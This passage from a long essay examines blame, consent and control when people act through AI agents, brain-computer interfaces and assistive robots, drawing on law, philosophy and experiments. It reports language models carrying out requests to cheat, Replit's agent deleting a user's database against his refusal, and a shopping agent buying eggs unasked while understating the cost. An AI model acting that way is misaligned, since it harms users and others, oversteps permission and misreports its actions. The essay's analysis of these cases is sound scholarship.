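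Steinert and colleagues consider this result unreasonable. If nobody answered for the damage, victims would be treated unfairly and society would have a strong reason to ban the devices. Courts could stretch the definition to cover a prosthetic arm, because it replaces part of the body. Stretching it to cover a drone or a computer program would be harder, because criminal law must not punish people for conduct that the statute does not clearly cover.

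Legislatures could instead extend the definition to mental acts that produce an effect in the outside world, but that would cover too much. Steinert and colleagues imagine a person who has sexual thoughts about someone else, and the other person finds out and feels very uncomfortable. Because that effect was foreseeable, having the thoughts might become an offence. Laws that don't criminalise thoughts protect freedom of thought, and a reform would have to cover the robot without removing that protection.

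Rainey and colleagues also want the law to broaden its definition, and would treat most action through a BCI as ordinary action with a complicated tool. Steinert and colleagues note that even under the existing rules, a user might be liable for negligence in choosing to use the device, or for failing to stop it.

This legal problem is separate from Matthias's gap. The man who attacks someone with a robot has control and foresight, and the only obstacle to convicting him is a definition written before such devices existed. A better definition would not help in Bob's case, where the difficulty is finding out what he meant to do.

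### Acting on a passing thought

People often have ugly thoughts without acting on them. Miller imagines a man whose mind wanders in a dull meeting until he pictures throwing his water in a colleague's face. If a brain-computer interface controls his arm, the arm may throw the water. He is not to blame, because he did not choose to imagine it.

A plan is harder to excuse, because people choose to make plans. In Miller's fullest version of the case where a BCI carries out a plan too early, Terry is standing on top of a skyscraper with Gary, a business rival. He decides to push Gary off at some later time, but his conscience soon stops him. Barry forms the same plan and would have given it up too, but his BCI immediately makes his prosthetic arms push Gary, who falls to his death. Barry had learned in training that such mistakes were possible.

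Barry seems more to blame than Terry because Barry's plan led to Gary's death. Yet the only difference between the two men is a decoding error that neither could control. Miller resolves the conflict by asking what Barry could reasonably be expected to foresee. To foresee the death, Barry would have had to check every plan he formed, however fleeting, for what the device might do with it, which nobody could keep up in daily life.

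Checking only violent plans would not be enough either. In another of Miller's cases, a woman has left some income off her tax return and plans to submit it after answering a text message. Her BCI submits it at once, before her guilt can return and change her mind. Miller concludes that Barry is to blame for the plan but not for the death, and deserves no punishment for it.

That conclusion is in some tension with a comparison Miller draws. Jerry's car sometimes veers to the right, but he can't afford to repair it and has no other way to get to work. One evening it veers and kills a pedestrian. Miller thinks Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter. But Jerry needs his car much as Barry needs his arms. The best way to distinguish the two cases is that Jerry would have had to stay off the road in a car he knew to be dangerous, while Barry would have had to supervise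 his own mind all day. If that difference seems too small to justify treating them differently, Jerry deserves more sympathy than Miller gives him.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Many critics of the idea of a responsibility gap point to earlier choices. Bob may not have controlled the punch, but he chose to use the arm, and somebody chose to sell it. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a literature review, reports that some ethicists compare BCI users with drivers, parents and dog owners, who all take charge of something they cannot fully control.

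Rainey and colleagues note that limited control over a device seems to reduce the user's responsibility. But users know that their control is limited, and knowingly using an unreliable machine near other people can be reckless. Rainey and colleagues judge blame largely by how much the user needs the device. In their example, Nina depends on a wheelchair controlled by a brain-computer interface for her everyday life, while Rick drives one for fun. If each accidentally injures a bystander, Rick is more to blame, because he had no need to take the risk.

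Needing the chair doesn't excuse Nina in every case. She is blameless if it malfunctions or responds too slowly for her to correct it. If she was concentrating so hard on steering that she failed to see the bystander, she may need more training. She is responsible if she gave too little thought to the chance of hitting someone.

By this standard Fowler resembles Rick, since he could have searched for eggs himself. The comparison also shows a limit of tracing. It always leads back to an earlier choice, but that choice may have been reasonable. Fowler risked little by leaving his desk. If the provider had also done everything it reasonably could, neither Fowler nor the provider would be at fault, and a responsibility gap would remain, though a much smaller one than Matthias describes.

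### Paying and answering without blame

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, which obscures the reply that victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame. The law often makes people pay without blaming them, as Europe's new product liability rules do with manufacturers. In Matthias's example of a loss that was nobody's fault, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Society bears the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance.

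Liability without fault works less well as a basis for punishment, because a prison sentence normally implies that the prisoner did wrong. It also doesn't fully account for Barry's case. If his insurer paid Gary's family and Barry was indifferent, most people would think he had missed something.

Miller suggests that Barry owes something close to what the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own feels worse than a bystander does, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Gary's family might also reasonably refuse to be in the same room as Barry, even if they accept that he never meant to push. Miller is more doubtful that Barry owes an apology, at least one that admits fault.

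Other philosophers go beyond regret and propose a duty. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Goetze argues for vicarious responsibility based on moral entanglement with what a machine does. This suits providers better than agent-regret does, because a company has no feelings but can explain what happened, repair the damage and change the product. Matthias's own account of responsibility includes being able to explain oneself when asked.

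### Whom observers blame

Experiments on driving show that people usually blame someone for a crash. If they saw a gap in responsibility in these cases, they should tend to say that nobody was to blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver and a standby driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

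Partly automated cars give the driver little time to react when the automation fails. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers, Siebert and colleagues found that participants recognized this but still put most of the blame on the driver.

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, compared how people judged a car warning system that used AI and one that did not. Participants regarded both as mere tools but assigned a share of the responsibility only to the one with AI. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed.

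Observers seem to have similar attitudes to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes a German survey by Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, which found strong support for holding BCI users responsible for what they do through the device. Most BCI researchers in an earlier survey agreed. Users apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least for actions that fail or cause harm. They may be making excuses, but a BCI can weaken a person's feeling of having caused a movement, so they may also be describing something observers can't see.

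These findings are evidence against the prediction that blame will disappear, but they do not show that the blame is fair. Matthias worried that people would be unjustly blamed for things they could not control, and the drivers in partly automated cars seem to be an example. The driving studies are also less informative about an agent that acts while its user is away, since a driver is supposed to be watching the road.

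### Vague goals as a way to avoid blame

The users in the cases so far were unlucky, but a user might also leave a wish unstated on purpose, so that the AI does something the user would be ashamed to ask for.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Over ten rolls, an honest player would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to give a machine one of three kinds of instruction for reporting them.

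| Who reported | What the participant specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each result | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Which of three sets of past reports it should learn from | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

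In a further experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

To cheat with rules, a participant has to write down the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six whenever the die shows a one. With the dial, the participant only has to express an interest in profit, and the machine infers that it should lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to look dishonest to themselves or others. A vague goal makes it easier to cheat without looking dishonest, since the participant never asked for a false report.

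The ranking of the interfaces supports this explanation but doesn't fully establish it. Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% when participants had to spell out every rule. The researchers had not expected this drop, and vagueness can't explain it. Handing over the task may itself make cheating feel less personal. The researchers also found no clear pattern in participants' answers about their moral emotions.

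Participants had deniability without being truly ignorant of the outcome. When the researchers showed the example reports to a separate group, most people correctly predicted how a machine trained on each set would behave. A participant who picked the set of all sixes could therefore foresee the result, and had chosen it freely from three options. By Matthias's own test, that participant is responsible, and the interface only helps make it look as if there is a responsibility gap.

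Most people now direct AI agents with written instructions, which produced less cheating than the dial. The 390 people who wrote instructions for the same game said they had asked for some dishonesty in about a quarter of them, roughly the rate found with explicit rules. They requested no more cheating from machines than from human helpers. But written instructions can also hint at cheating without asking for it. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

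A human helper can refuse to act on a hint, or even an order. When participants asked for full cheating in the die game, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In a second game, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Across the two games, human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests, although refusing cost them money. These models are now old, and the sums at stake were small.

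The best remedy in the experiments was an explicit ban on the particular lie, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well. Köbis and colleagues also advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret them.

This is a problem for any rule that judges users by what they expressly approved. Under Yao's framework for the Davos sponsorship, a log showing an authorized goal and an unapproved means would count in the user's favour. Heyneman deserved that protection if he never wanted a sponsorship. But a user who set the dial to profit would leave much the same record, even though the machine had correctly inferred what he wanted. Desai and Riedl's proposal that agents explain their plans before acting would distinguish the two users, because Heyneman could refuse, while the other user would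 have to refuse or approve the plan on the record.

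## Whether a predicted wish can count as consent

Consent makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. For example, taking a friend's car would be theft if the friend hadn't agreed to lend it. If Fowler had agreed to pay $31.43 for eggs, he would have had little to complain about. An AI agent that acts on inferred intent does not have the user's agreement. At best, it has correctly predicted that the user would agree.

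### Four kinds of consent

| Kind | What the person has done | Everyday example | Counterpart in an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | Agreed to this act in words or by a clear signal | A patient signs a form for an operation | A user presses "confirm" on an order |
| Implied | Behaved in a way that shows agreement to this act | A patient rolls up a sleeve for an injection | A user pushes a joystick toward a cup, knowing the robot arm will help |
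| Standing | Agreed in advance to acts of a certain type | A householder gives a neighbour a key to water the plants during any absence | A user lets an agent reorder coffee whenever it runs low |
| Hypothetical | Nothing, but would agree if asked | A doctor gives blood to an unconscious patient who would want it | An agent buys eggs because it predicts the user would say yes |

Express, implied and standing consent all rest on something the person did to permit the act, whereas hypothetical consent rests on a claim about what the person would do if asked.

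Implied consent is easy to apply too broadly. A shopper who has bought eggs every Friday for a year will probably buy them again, but she bought those eggs because she wanted them, not to give anyone else permission to buy more. Even implied authority in agency law requires that the principal has given the agent something to do.

### Accuracy and authority

A correct prediction that someone would agree is evidence about that person, but it is not an agreement, because the person has not yet decided anything.

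Dworkin (1973), in *The Original Position*, used this point against the philosopher John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by arguing that people ignorant of their own talents and tastes would choose them. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In one of his examples, two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. Perhaps he would have agreed before the game to throw in such a hand, but that adds nothing to the real argument for doing so, which is that it is fair.

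A prediction can also correctly describe what someone wanted earlier but not what they want now. Dworkin imagines someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable. Forcing the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday would be unfair. An agent that sold it at that price on Wednesday, based on what it knew about the owner on Monday, would make the same mistake.

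Dworkin accepts that hypothetical agreement sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think the man would accept a transfusion, that helps justify giving it even if the man later objects. He has lost nothing by not being consulted, because he would have consented at the time. A provider might try to use the same argument to defend any purchase its customer would have approved.

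Enoch (2017) draws a distinction in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that limits this defence. People want others to treat them in line with their deepest commitments, which Enoch calls non-alienation. They also want the last word on matters that are theirs to decide, which he calls sovereignty. Acting on a prediction can serve non-alienation. For example, if an unconscious patient is a Christian Scientist who would refuse a transfusion, the doctor has a reason to withhold it, even if the doctor thinks the doctrine is false.

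Sovereignty requires an actual decision. Enoch imagines his daughter refusing to pass the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments depends on salt, but the choice is his, whatever he would have chosen under other conditions. He also mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which an absent colleague would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who took it without asking. The colleague would have grounds for complaint even though the borrower correctly predicted that the answer would be yes.

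Predictions are a better guide to how an assistant should do a task than to whether it should do the task at all. If a user asks an agent to order dinner, it should take into account that she is vegetarian, but knowing what she likes does not entitle it to order dinner unasked. A prediction counts for even less after the user has refused. Replit's agent could not have justified deleting Lemkin's database by showing that he would have made an exception if asked.

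### Consent as a state of mind or a communicated act

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, holds that consent is a state of mind in which a person waives their objection to an act, and that words and gestures are evidence of it. On the rival behavioural view, the person must also communicate that state of mind, or at least try to.

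On the behavioural view, when the user of a robot arm pushes a joystick toward a cup, the push can itself be part of consenting to the arm's help, if she does it partly to direct the arm. Her habit of drinking tea at four o'clock can't be part of consenting, because she isn't telling anyone anything by it. On Alexander's view, both the push and the habit are only evidence of what she has decided, though the push is much better evidence.

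The theories differ more sharply over brain signals. Renzo (2022, *Defective Normative Powers*) imagines a device that reliably detects desires, such as a wish to lend someone a car. Even if it never failed, the borrower would still have to wait for permission, because people can decide not to allow what they desire. Renzo then imagines a device that detects the decision to waive a claim. If consent is a state of mind, taking the car when this device lights up seems permissible. Since a light that comes on by itself communicates no more than sweating does, defenders of the behavioural view have to say that consent is still missing.

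No existing BCI comes close to the second device. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably separate imagining a chess move from intending it, and half-formed speech intentions pose a similar problem. A decoder that detects what its user wants is at most the first device, so its output would not count as consent under either theory. A user who deliberately spells out "yes" through a BCI, however, has consented under both.

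Renzo's own view adds that the person who receives consent must, ideally, respond to signs of what the other has actually decided. Renzo tests this with a case from Mollie Gerver, in which a hurricane threatens the porch of Katya's neighbour, who is abroad and cannot reach her. Katya infers that he would want her to come onto his property and reinforce the porch. She may well be right to act on this inference, but Renzo denies that she has the neighbour's consent in the full sense, because she would have drawn the same inference even if he had decided on a whim to keep her out.

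An assistant that relies on data about similar users is in Katya's position, because its prediction stays the same whatever this user decides today. Renzo would not call such inferences consent, even if they proved more accurate in the long run than waiting for a sign. Katya also has a better excuse than most assistants, because she could not ask and they usually can.

An agent's guess may happen to match what the user has already decided. Renzo calls a similar case defective consent. A father watching a security camera sees his estranged son about to take money from his car and decides to allow it. The son does not violate his father's consent, but he may still owe an apology because he acted without regard to it. By the same reasoning, an agent's provider could owe the user an explanation for a lucky guess.

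### Tacit understanding and approval fatigue

One argument for counting a predicted wish as consent is that partners, siblings and friends often act on each other's unstated wishes, and few of them feel wronged. Renzo accepts that this can be full consent without communication, provided that one person is tracking the other's decision and the other knows it. Work would be slow without similar trust. A business-law textbook from Lumen Learning points out that agents would be of little use if they could do only what their principals had spelled out, because listing every duty would take too much effort and third parties would hesitate to deal with the agent.

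This is a good argument against asking about everything, but the comparison with partners overstates what current assistants can do. A partner can see the other person's face and stop if they frown. A shopping agent's user may have left the room, as Fowler had, and usually doesn't know what the agent has inferred about her.

Constant requests also produce approval fatigue, in which people approve without thinking. OpenAI has warned about this habitual confirmation, which makes approval weaker evidence of what a user wants. In a hypothetical example, a user wants 90% of the acts an agent proposes. While she reads the requests carefully, she approves 98% of the acts she wants and 5% of those she doesn't, so her approval raises the probability that she wants an act from 90% to over 99%. After months of requests, she approves 99% of the acts she wants and 90% of the others, so her approval raises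 the probability only to about 91%.

At that point, a good prediction may be better evidence of her wishes than her own click. The click may not be real consent either, because both theories require a decision behind it. The shop can see only the click, so it is reasonable to hold her to the order. A provider that trained her to click has a much weaker claim to rely on her approval. The agent must still ask sometimes, because even a tired user can refuse a purchase she notices, but it would be better to ask less often and about acts that matter more.

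### Patients who cannot be asked

Medicine has the most developed practice of acting on predicted wishes. When patients cannot decide for themselves, relatives or other surrogates often have to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that others ought to decide the same way.

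It is hard to know what a patient would want. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), surrogates' predictions are rarely more than 68% accurate, even among close relatives. An earlier proposal, the patient preference predictor, would use surveys to estimate what people of a similar age and background would choose. Critics objected that a patient's treatment should not depend on what other people want.

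Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded by proposing to train a language model further on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and other material. They begin with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most similar women would refuse it, while S's own writing suggests that she would want it. The predictor would advise the people making the decision, ideally with permission S had given beforehand.

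Results so far are modest. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its models were more accurate than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. How good that is depends partly on how evenly people's preferences are split. If 65% of a group want resuscitation, guessing "yes" for everyone is right 65% of the time.

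In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, an older model, on 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 of a patient's treatment choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy. In a separate experiment with five sample choices, accuracy was only 53%, close to chance for a choice between two options. The team behind the personalised predictor has reported a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype, in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*.

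People are not perfectly consistent. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes models of individuals, each based on more than 500 of that person's answers, that predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. This was about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that people repeated them only about 82% of the time. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

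Nobody can fully check these predictions on the patients who need them, because those patients cannot confirm the answer, and those who recover may no longer want what they wanted before. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge this in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a later reply to critics. They argue that relatives' predictions can't be fully checked either, so a fair test would compare the predictor with relatives, using scenarios put to people who can still answer.

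In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that the predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. If she wrote about life support, her family should read her own words, with their date and context. If she didn't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people while sounding like her. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would retrieve the patient's own statements. Its results would be easier to check than a prediction. But the argument is less convincing when the evidence consists of many small hints, because even if a search tool collected them, somebody would still have to judge what they add up to.

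Another objection, which would apply even to a perfect predictor, is that predicting a patient's wishes does not let her exercise control over her treatment. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, rank a patient's earlier expressed decision above any presumed preference, and put the patient's general best interests last. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives, in which people record instructions for their future care, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient exercises control by writing a directive, whereas emails that support a prediction are only evidence of what she wants.

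Patients may also care about how others reach the decision. Earp and colleagues report that when researchers told patients that surrogates often don't know their preferences, 21.8% still gave priority to involving their family. Other patients might object to a prediction based on their social media posts. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* adds that doctors and relatives might be obliged to follow a very accurate predictor, which would leave them less room to consider the patient's best interests.

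Medicine therefore offers little support for a shopping agent that buys on a prediction. S cannot answer, and someone has to decide about her treatment, whereas Fowler could have answered a message and did not need the eggs urgently. Ballantyne and Style propose using the predictor to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct and approve it, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. This approach would suit assistants better because it saves the person effort but leaves the decision to them.

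### Approval after the act

A user may also approve something the agent has already done. This is ratification, which the American Law Institute defines as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Ratification gives the act the same effect as if the agent had actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires the principal to make "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act while knowing all the relevant events. The instruction is written for cases in which someone was claiming to act as an agent, so it applies to software only by analogy.

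Ratification, where a user approves an action afterwards, settles the legal consequences but doesn't show that the agent had permission when it acted. Renzo argues that nobody can consent to past conduct, because if they could, people could never be sure that what they had done was permissible. A user who approves an unexpected purchase agrees to pay for it, but the agent still overstepped by making it without permission.

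The knowledge requirement would have mattered in Fowler's case. Operator's message to him understated the total, so if he had replied "fine" to that message alone, he would have approved the purchase without knowing a material fact. Page writes in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts* that a principal may generally undo such a ratification, except against people who relied on it in good faith.

A principal's silence can count as consent once the principal knows the facts. Harris, in *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, concludes that a principal can be bound by approving the act, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object. Under a comment in the Restatement, quoted in *Panamerican Operating, Inc., a Texas Corporation v. Maud Smith Estate*, silence counts as assent when a reasonable person would have spoken up.

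Keeping the goods is stronger evidence of consent than silence. Page says in *What Amounts To Ratification* that keeping the benefits of an unauthorized contract, with full knowledge of the material facts, ratifies it. This rule is fair to a buyer who uses an unwanted lamp for a month instead of returning it, but it would be harsh on one who eats eggs that the shop won't take back, since throwing them away would help nobody. Keeping goods should count for much less when returning them is impossible or costs more than they are worth.

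Failing to press "undo" is often even weaker evidence of consent. Someone who sees a corrected word and then sends the message has accepted the correction, but someone whose agent makes and logs 200 small changes a day may never have seen the one that matters. The provider also decides how prominent the button is and how long it works, so it could make objecting difficult and then treat the lack of objections as approval. An unpressed button should count as consent only if the user noticed the act, understood its important effects, and had the time and physical ability to reverse it. Some people who use brain-computer interfaces, for example, may not be able to respond within a few seconds.

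### What standing permission has to specify

Standing permission lets a user make one careful decision instead of many hurried ones. It covers an unstated wish only if the user has specified the type of act, though she doesn't have to name each occasion. The American Law Institute applies a similar rule when a principal excuses conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The principal must consent to a specific act, or to a specified type of act that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also disclose the material facts.

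Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes European digital identity wallets that could record an agent's spending cap, the duration of its authority and the actions it may take. Signed payment mandates serve a similar purpose for purchases. Rida notes that acts beyond such limits generally do not bind the user, unless the agent had apparent authority. A permission to act on inferred wishes also needs to cover the inference itself, and should state:

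- the type of act, such as reordering household supplies
- the limits on price, quantity and sellers
- the evidence the agent may use, such as past orders but not private messages
- when the permission expires and how to withdraw it
- which acts still need approval, especially those that are hard to reverse or affect other people.

Suppose a user lets an agent reorder her usual coffee when her past orders suggest she is running out, for up to $20 a bag, until the end of June. The agent buys a bag, with no record that a friend has just given her one. Its prediction was wrong, but the purchase was within her permission, and she has accepted the risk of reasonable mistakes like this one. By contrast, an instruction to "buy whatever I would want" names no type of act and sets no limit, so the agent would be acting on little more than its own prediction.

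Permission can also end before its expiry date. Under the Restatement, an agent's authority ends when the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. If the coffee drinker mentions that she has given up caffeine, the agent should stop reordering even though she hasn't changed the setting. It can reasonably stop on weaker evidence than it would need to start buying something new, because a mistaken purchase spends her money, and after a mistaken pause she only has to answer a question.

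## Whether the user controls what an assisted device does

Giving a device permission to help doesn't determine who controls the movement that follows. Suppose a woman agrees to let a robot arm help her reach for a cup, and the arm knocks over a glass. Whether she is to blame depends partly on how much control she had. Asking her whether the movement felt like her own may not show this, because that feeling, called the sense of agency, can be strong when a machine produces most of the movement and absent when the user's own brain signals drive the device.

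### How shared control combines two commands

Many shared-control systems compute a movement as a weighted average of two commands. Collier, Narayan and Admoni give the usual formula in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*:

output = a × (machine's command) + (1 − a) × (user's command)

Each command is a velocity, with a direction and a speed. The weight a runs from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the machine steers alone. Many systems increase this weight as their estimate of the user's goal becomes more certain. Once the user's movements suggest that she is reaching for the cup, the machine steers more strongly towards it.

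Suppose she pushes the joystick to the right while the machine steers straight ahead at the same speed, and a is 0.75. The output is then 0.75 forward and 0.25 to the right. The arm moves mostly forward, at an angle of arctan(0.75/0.25), or about 72 degrees, from the direction she pushed. The angle would be 45 degrees if a were 0.5, and about 18 degrees if a were 0.25.

The weight alone does not determine how much the machine changes a movement. The same setting can adjust her movement slightly at one moment and override it at the next. If she and the machine both steer forward, the arm goes forward whatever the value of a. If their directions are 20 degrees apart and a is 0.75, the arm departs from her push by only 15 degrees, which she might take for a helpful correction.

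Other designs divide the decisions between the user and the machine instead of averaging their commands. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, a person uses brain signals to choose which food to eat and how big a piece to cut, and two robotic limbs do the rest. The person makes the choices that matter most to the meal, even though the machine produces nearly all the movement.

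Some devices leave the user less to decide. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which a brain signal only starts a fully programmed action. These systems can outperform direct control, but users preferred more control. A device may also override its user's commands. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*, shared control in such devices has mainly been used for emergency stopping, obstacle avoidance and semi-autonomous navigation.

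### How much control people feel

Collier and colleagues asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to a small can with a joystick, at five values of a from 0 to 1. The formula set only the arm's direction. Participants controlled its speed with the joystick, so the arm stopped when they let go. With more help, the arm took shorter paths, but participants felt less in control. In some trials with a lot of help, though, the path was close to the best possible and the participant still rated their control above neutral.

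In a second part of the study, participants could choose the value of *a* with a dial. In 54% of the 192 trials, its average value was at or close to 0.5. In 20% it was around 1, and in only 5% it was 0. The dial was initially set to 0.5, which may have drawn participants towards that value, so these figures may not reflect a preference for an even split. In two-thirds of the trials, participants didn't change the setting once the trial was under way.

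*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports a very different pattern. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar, without being told that a computer was helping. At 33% automation, the computer removed a third of the error, so a cursor that would have been 100 pixels off centre appeared 67 pixels off. This is the same weighted average with *a* = 0.33, applied to positions instead of velocities.

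In the first of two experiments, each with 30 people, participants felt more in control at 33% automation than when they steered alone. Their ratings at 66%, and at 80%, 85% and 90% in the second experiment, did not differ significantly from those for steering alone, although at 90% a 100-pixel mistake appeared as a 10-pixel one. Felt control fell below that level only at 95% and 100%. A sample of 30 can miss a small difference, but the results still contrast sharply with those for the robot arm.

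Automation can also take over a task one step at a time. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) had 13 people supervise a simulated aircraft. Changing course when another aircraft appeared on the route took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to engage it. Across four conditions, the computer took over first the choice, then the entry and finally the button, and participants felt less in control with each step it took over.

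In three of those conditions, participants still pressed the button but felt less in control when the computer had chosen the heading. A user who presses "confirm" on an AI agent's plan is in a similar position.

Berberian and colleagues also measured the sense of agency indirectly. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, which psychologists call intentional binding. As the simulator became more automated, participants judged the gap between the command and its result to be longer, which suggests they felt less like the cause.

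*The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes a similar test of assisted pointing. Participants moved a mouse to a target with varying amounts of help from the computer, clicked, and estimated how long after the click a tone sounded. Binding persisted with mild help but fell significantly with medium and high help, even though the computer was doing what they wanted.

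A user's sense of agency may depend more on who else is involved than on how much the machine does. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) showed 21 people a video of a household robot, described four ways of running it, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how much agency they would feel with each. The table gives the ratings the researchers' statistical model predicts for someone with no particular trust in third parties.

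| Robot | Does it act by itself? | Who programs or steers it | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | No | The user | 3.4 |
| Taught by the user | Yes | The user | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Operated remotely by a professional | No | The professional | 1.4 |

The rating fell by about 0.9 points when a robot the user had taught acted autonomously, and by 2.0 points when a professional steered the robot. Once a third party was involved, autonomy made almost no further difference. Trust in the third party raised the rating by 1.25 points, which would bring the remotely operated robot level with the one the user had taught.

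The fully autonomous robot in this survey could also start a chore without a command if it perceived a need, so it acted on what it inferred the user wanted. Participants seem to have regarded its manufacturer as someone else making decisions in their home. However, they were rating descriptions, and most had little experience with robots.

### Why the results differ

One common explanation of the sense of agency is that the brain compares the result it expects from an action with the result it perceives, and a mismatch weakens the feeling. By this account, people who push a robot arm to the right and see it go forward should feel less in control. Limerick and colleagues cite an experiment in which people attributed a cursor's movement to someone else when it differed from their joystick movement by more than 50 degrees. In the weighted average, two commands at right angles produce a difference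 that large when a exceeds about 0.54. That threshold may not apply to a robot arm, but it suggests why an a of 0.75 can feel like interference.

People can feel in control of an assisted device that doesn't move exactly as they steered it if the result is what they wanted. Ueda's participants wanted the cursor at the centre of the bar, and the computer's help moved it closer. They could see how close it was, but not where their own steering would have put it, so they could not easily tell how much the computer had helped. In other trials the computer increased their error by 66%, and they felt less in control than when they steered alone. In another experiment that Limerick and colleagues describe, reducing people's control of a joystick weakened binding when they missed the target, but this pattern did not appear when they hit it.

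Knowing about the help probably matters too. Collier and colleagues explained the assistance to their participants and, after each pair of trials, asked which had involved more of it. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, warn that people who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate them differently even if their feelings are the same. The robot-arm study may therefore overstate the decline in felt control. Wen and colleagues also describe a difficult computer game in which players felt more in control when the computer ignored only their mistakes. Other researchers later found the same effect in players who knew about the help, so secrecy cannot fully explain the increase.

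How much control users feel also depends on the kind of help. Wen and colleagues review a study in which people operated a construction machine remotely. Operators felt nearly as much control as in manual operation when the system blended their path with an ideal one, but much less when it steered towards the goal instead. With blending, operators can still see each of their movements reflected in the machine's.

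The studies also asked about different things. Ueda's participants rated their control over a cursor they had just moved, while Yang's survey included questions about free will, decision-making and responsibility. A user can feel that a joystick responds perfectly and still think the manufacturer is in charge.

Designers choose many of these conditions, so they can make users feel more in control without giving them more control. *Breathe with Me* (2025) suggests that synchronizing a robot with signals from the user's body could create a sense of shared embodiment even when the user does not directly control the robot's actions. This could make assistance more comfortable, but it would also make a user's statement that she felt in control less useful to a court.

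### AI copilots for brain-computer interfaces

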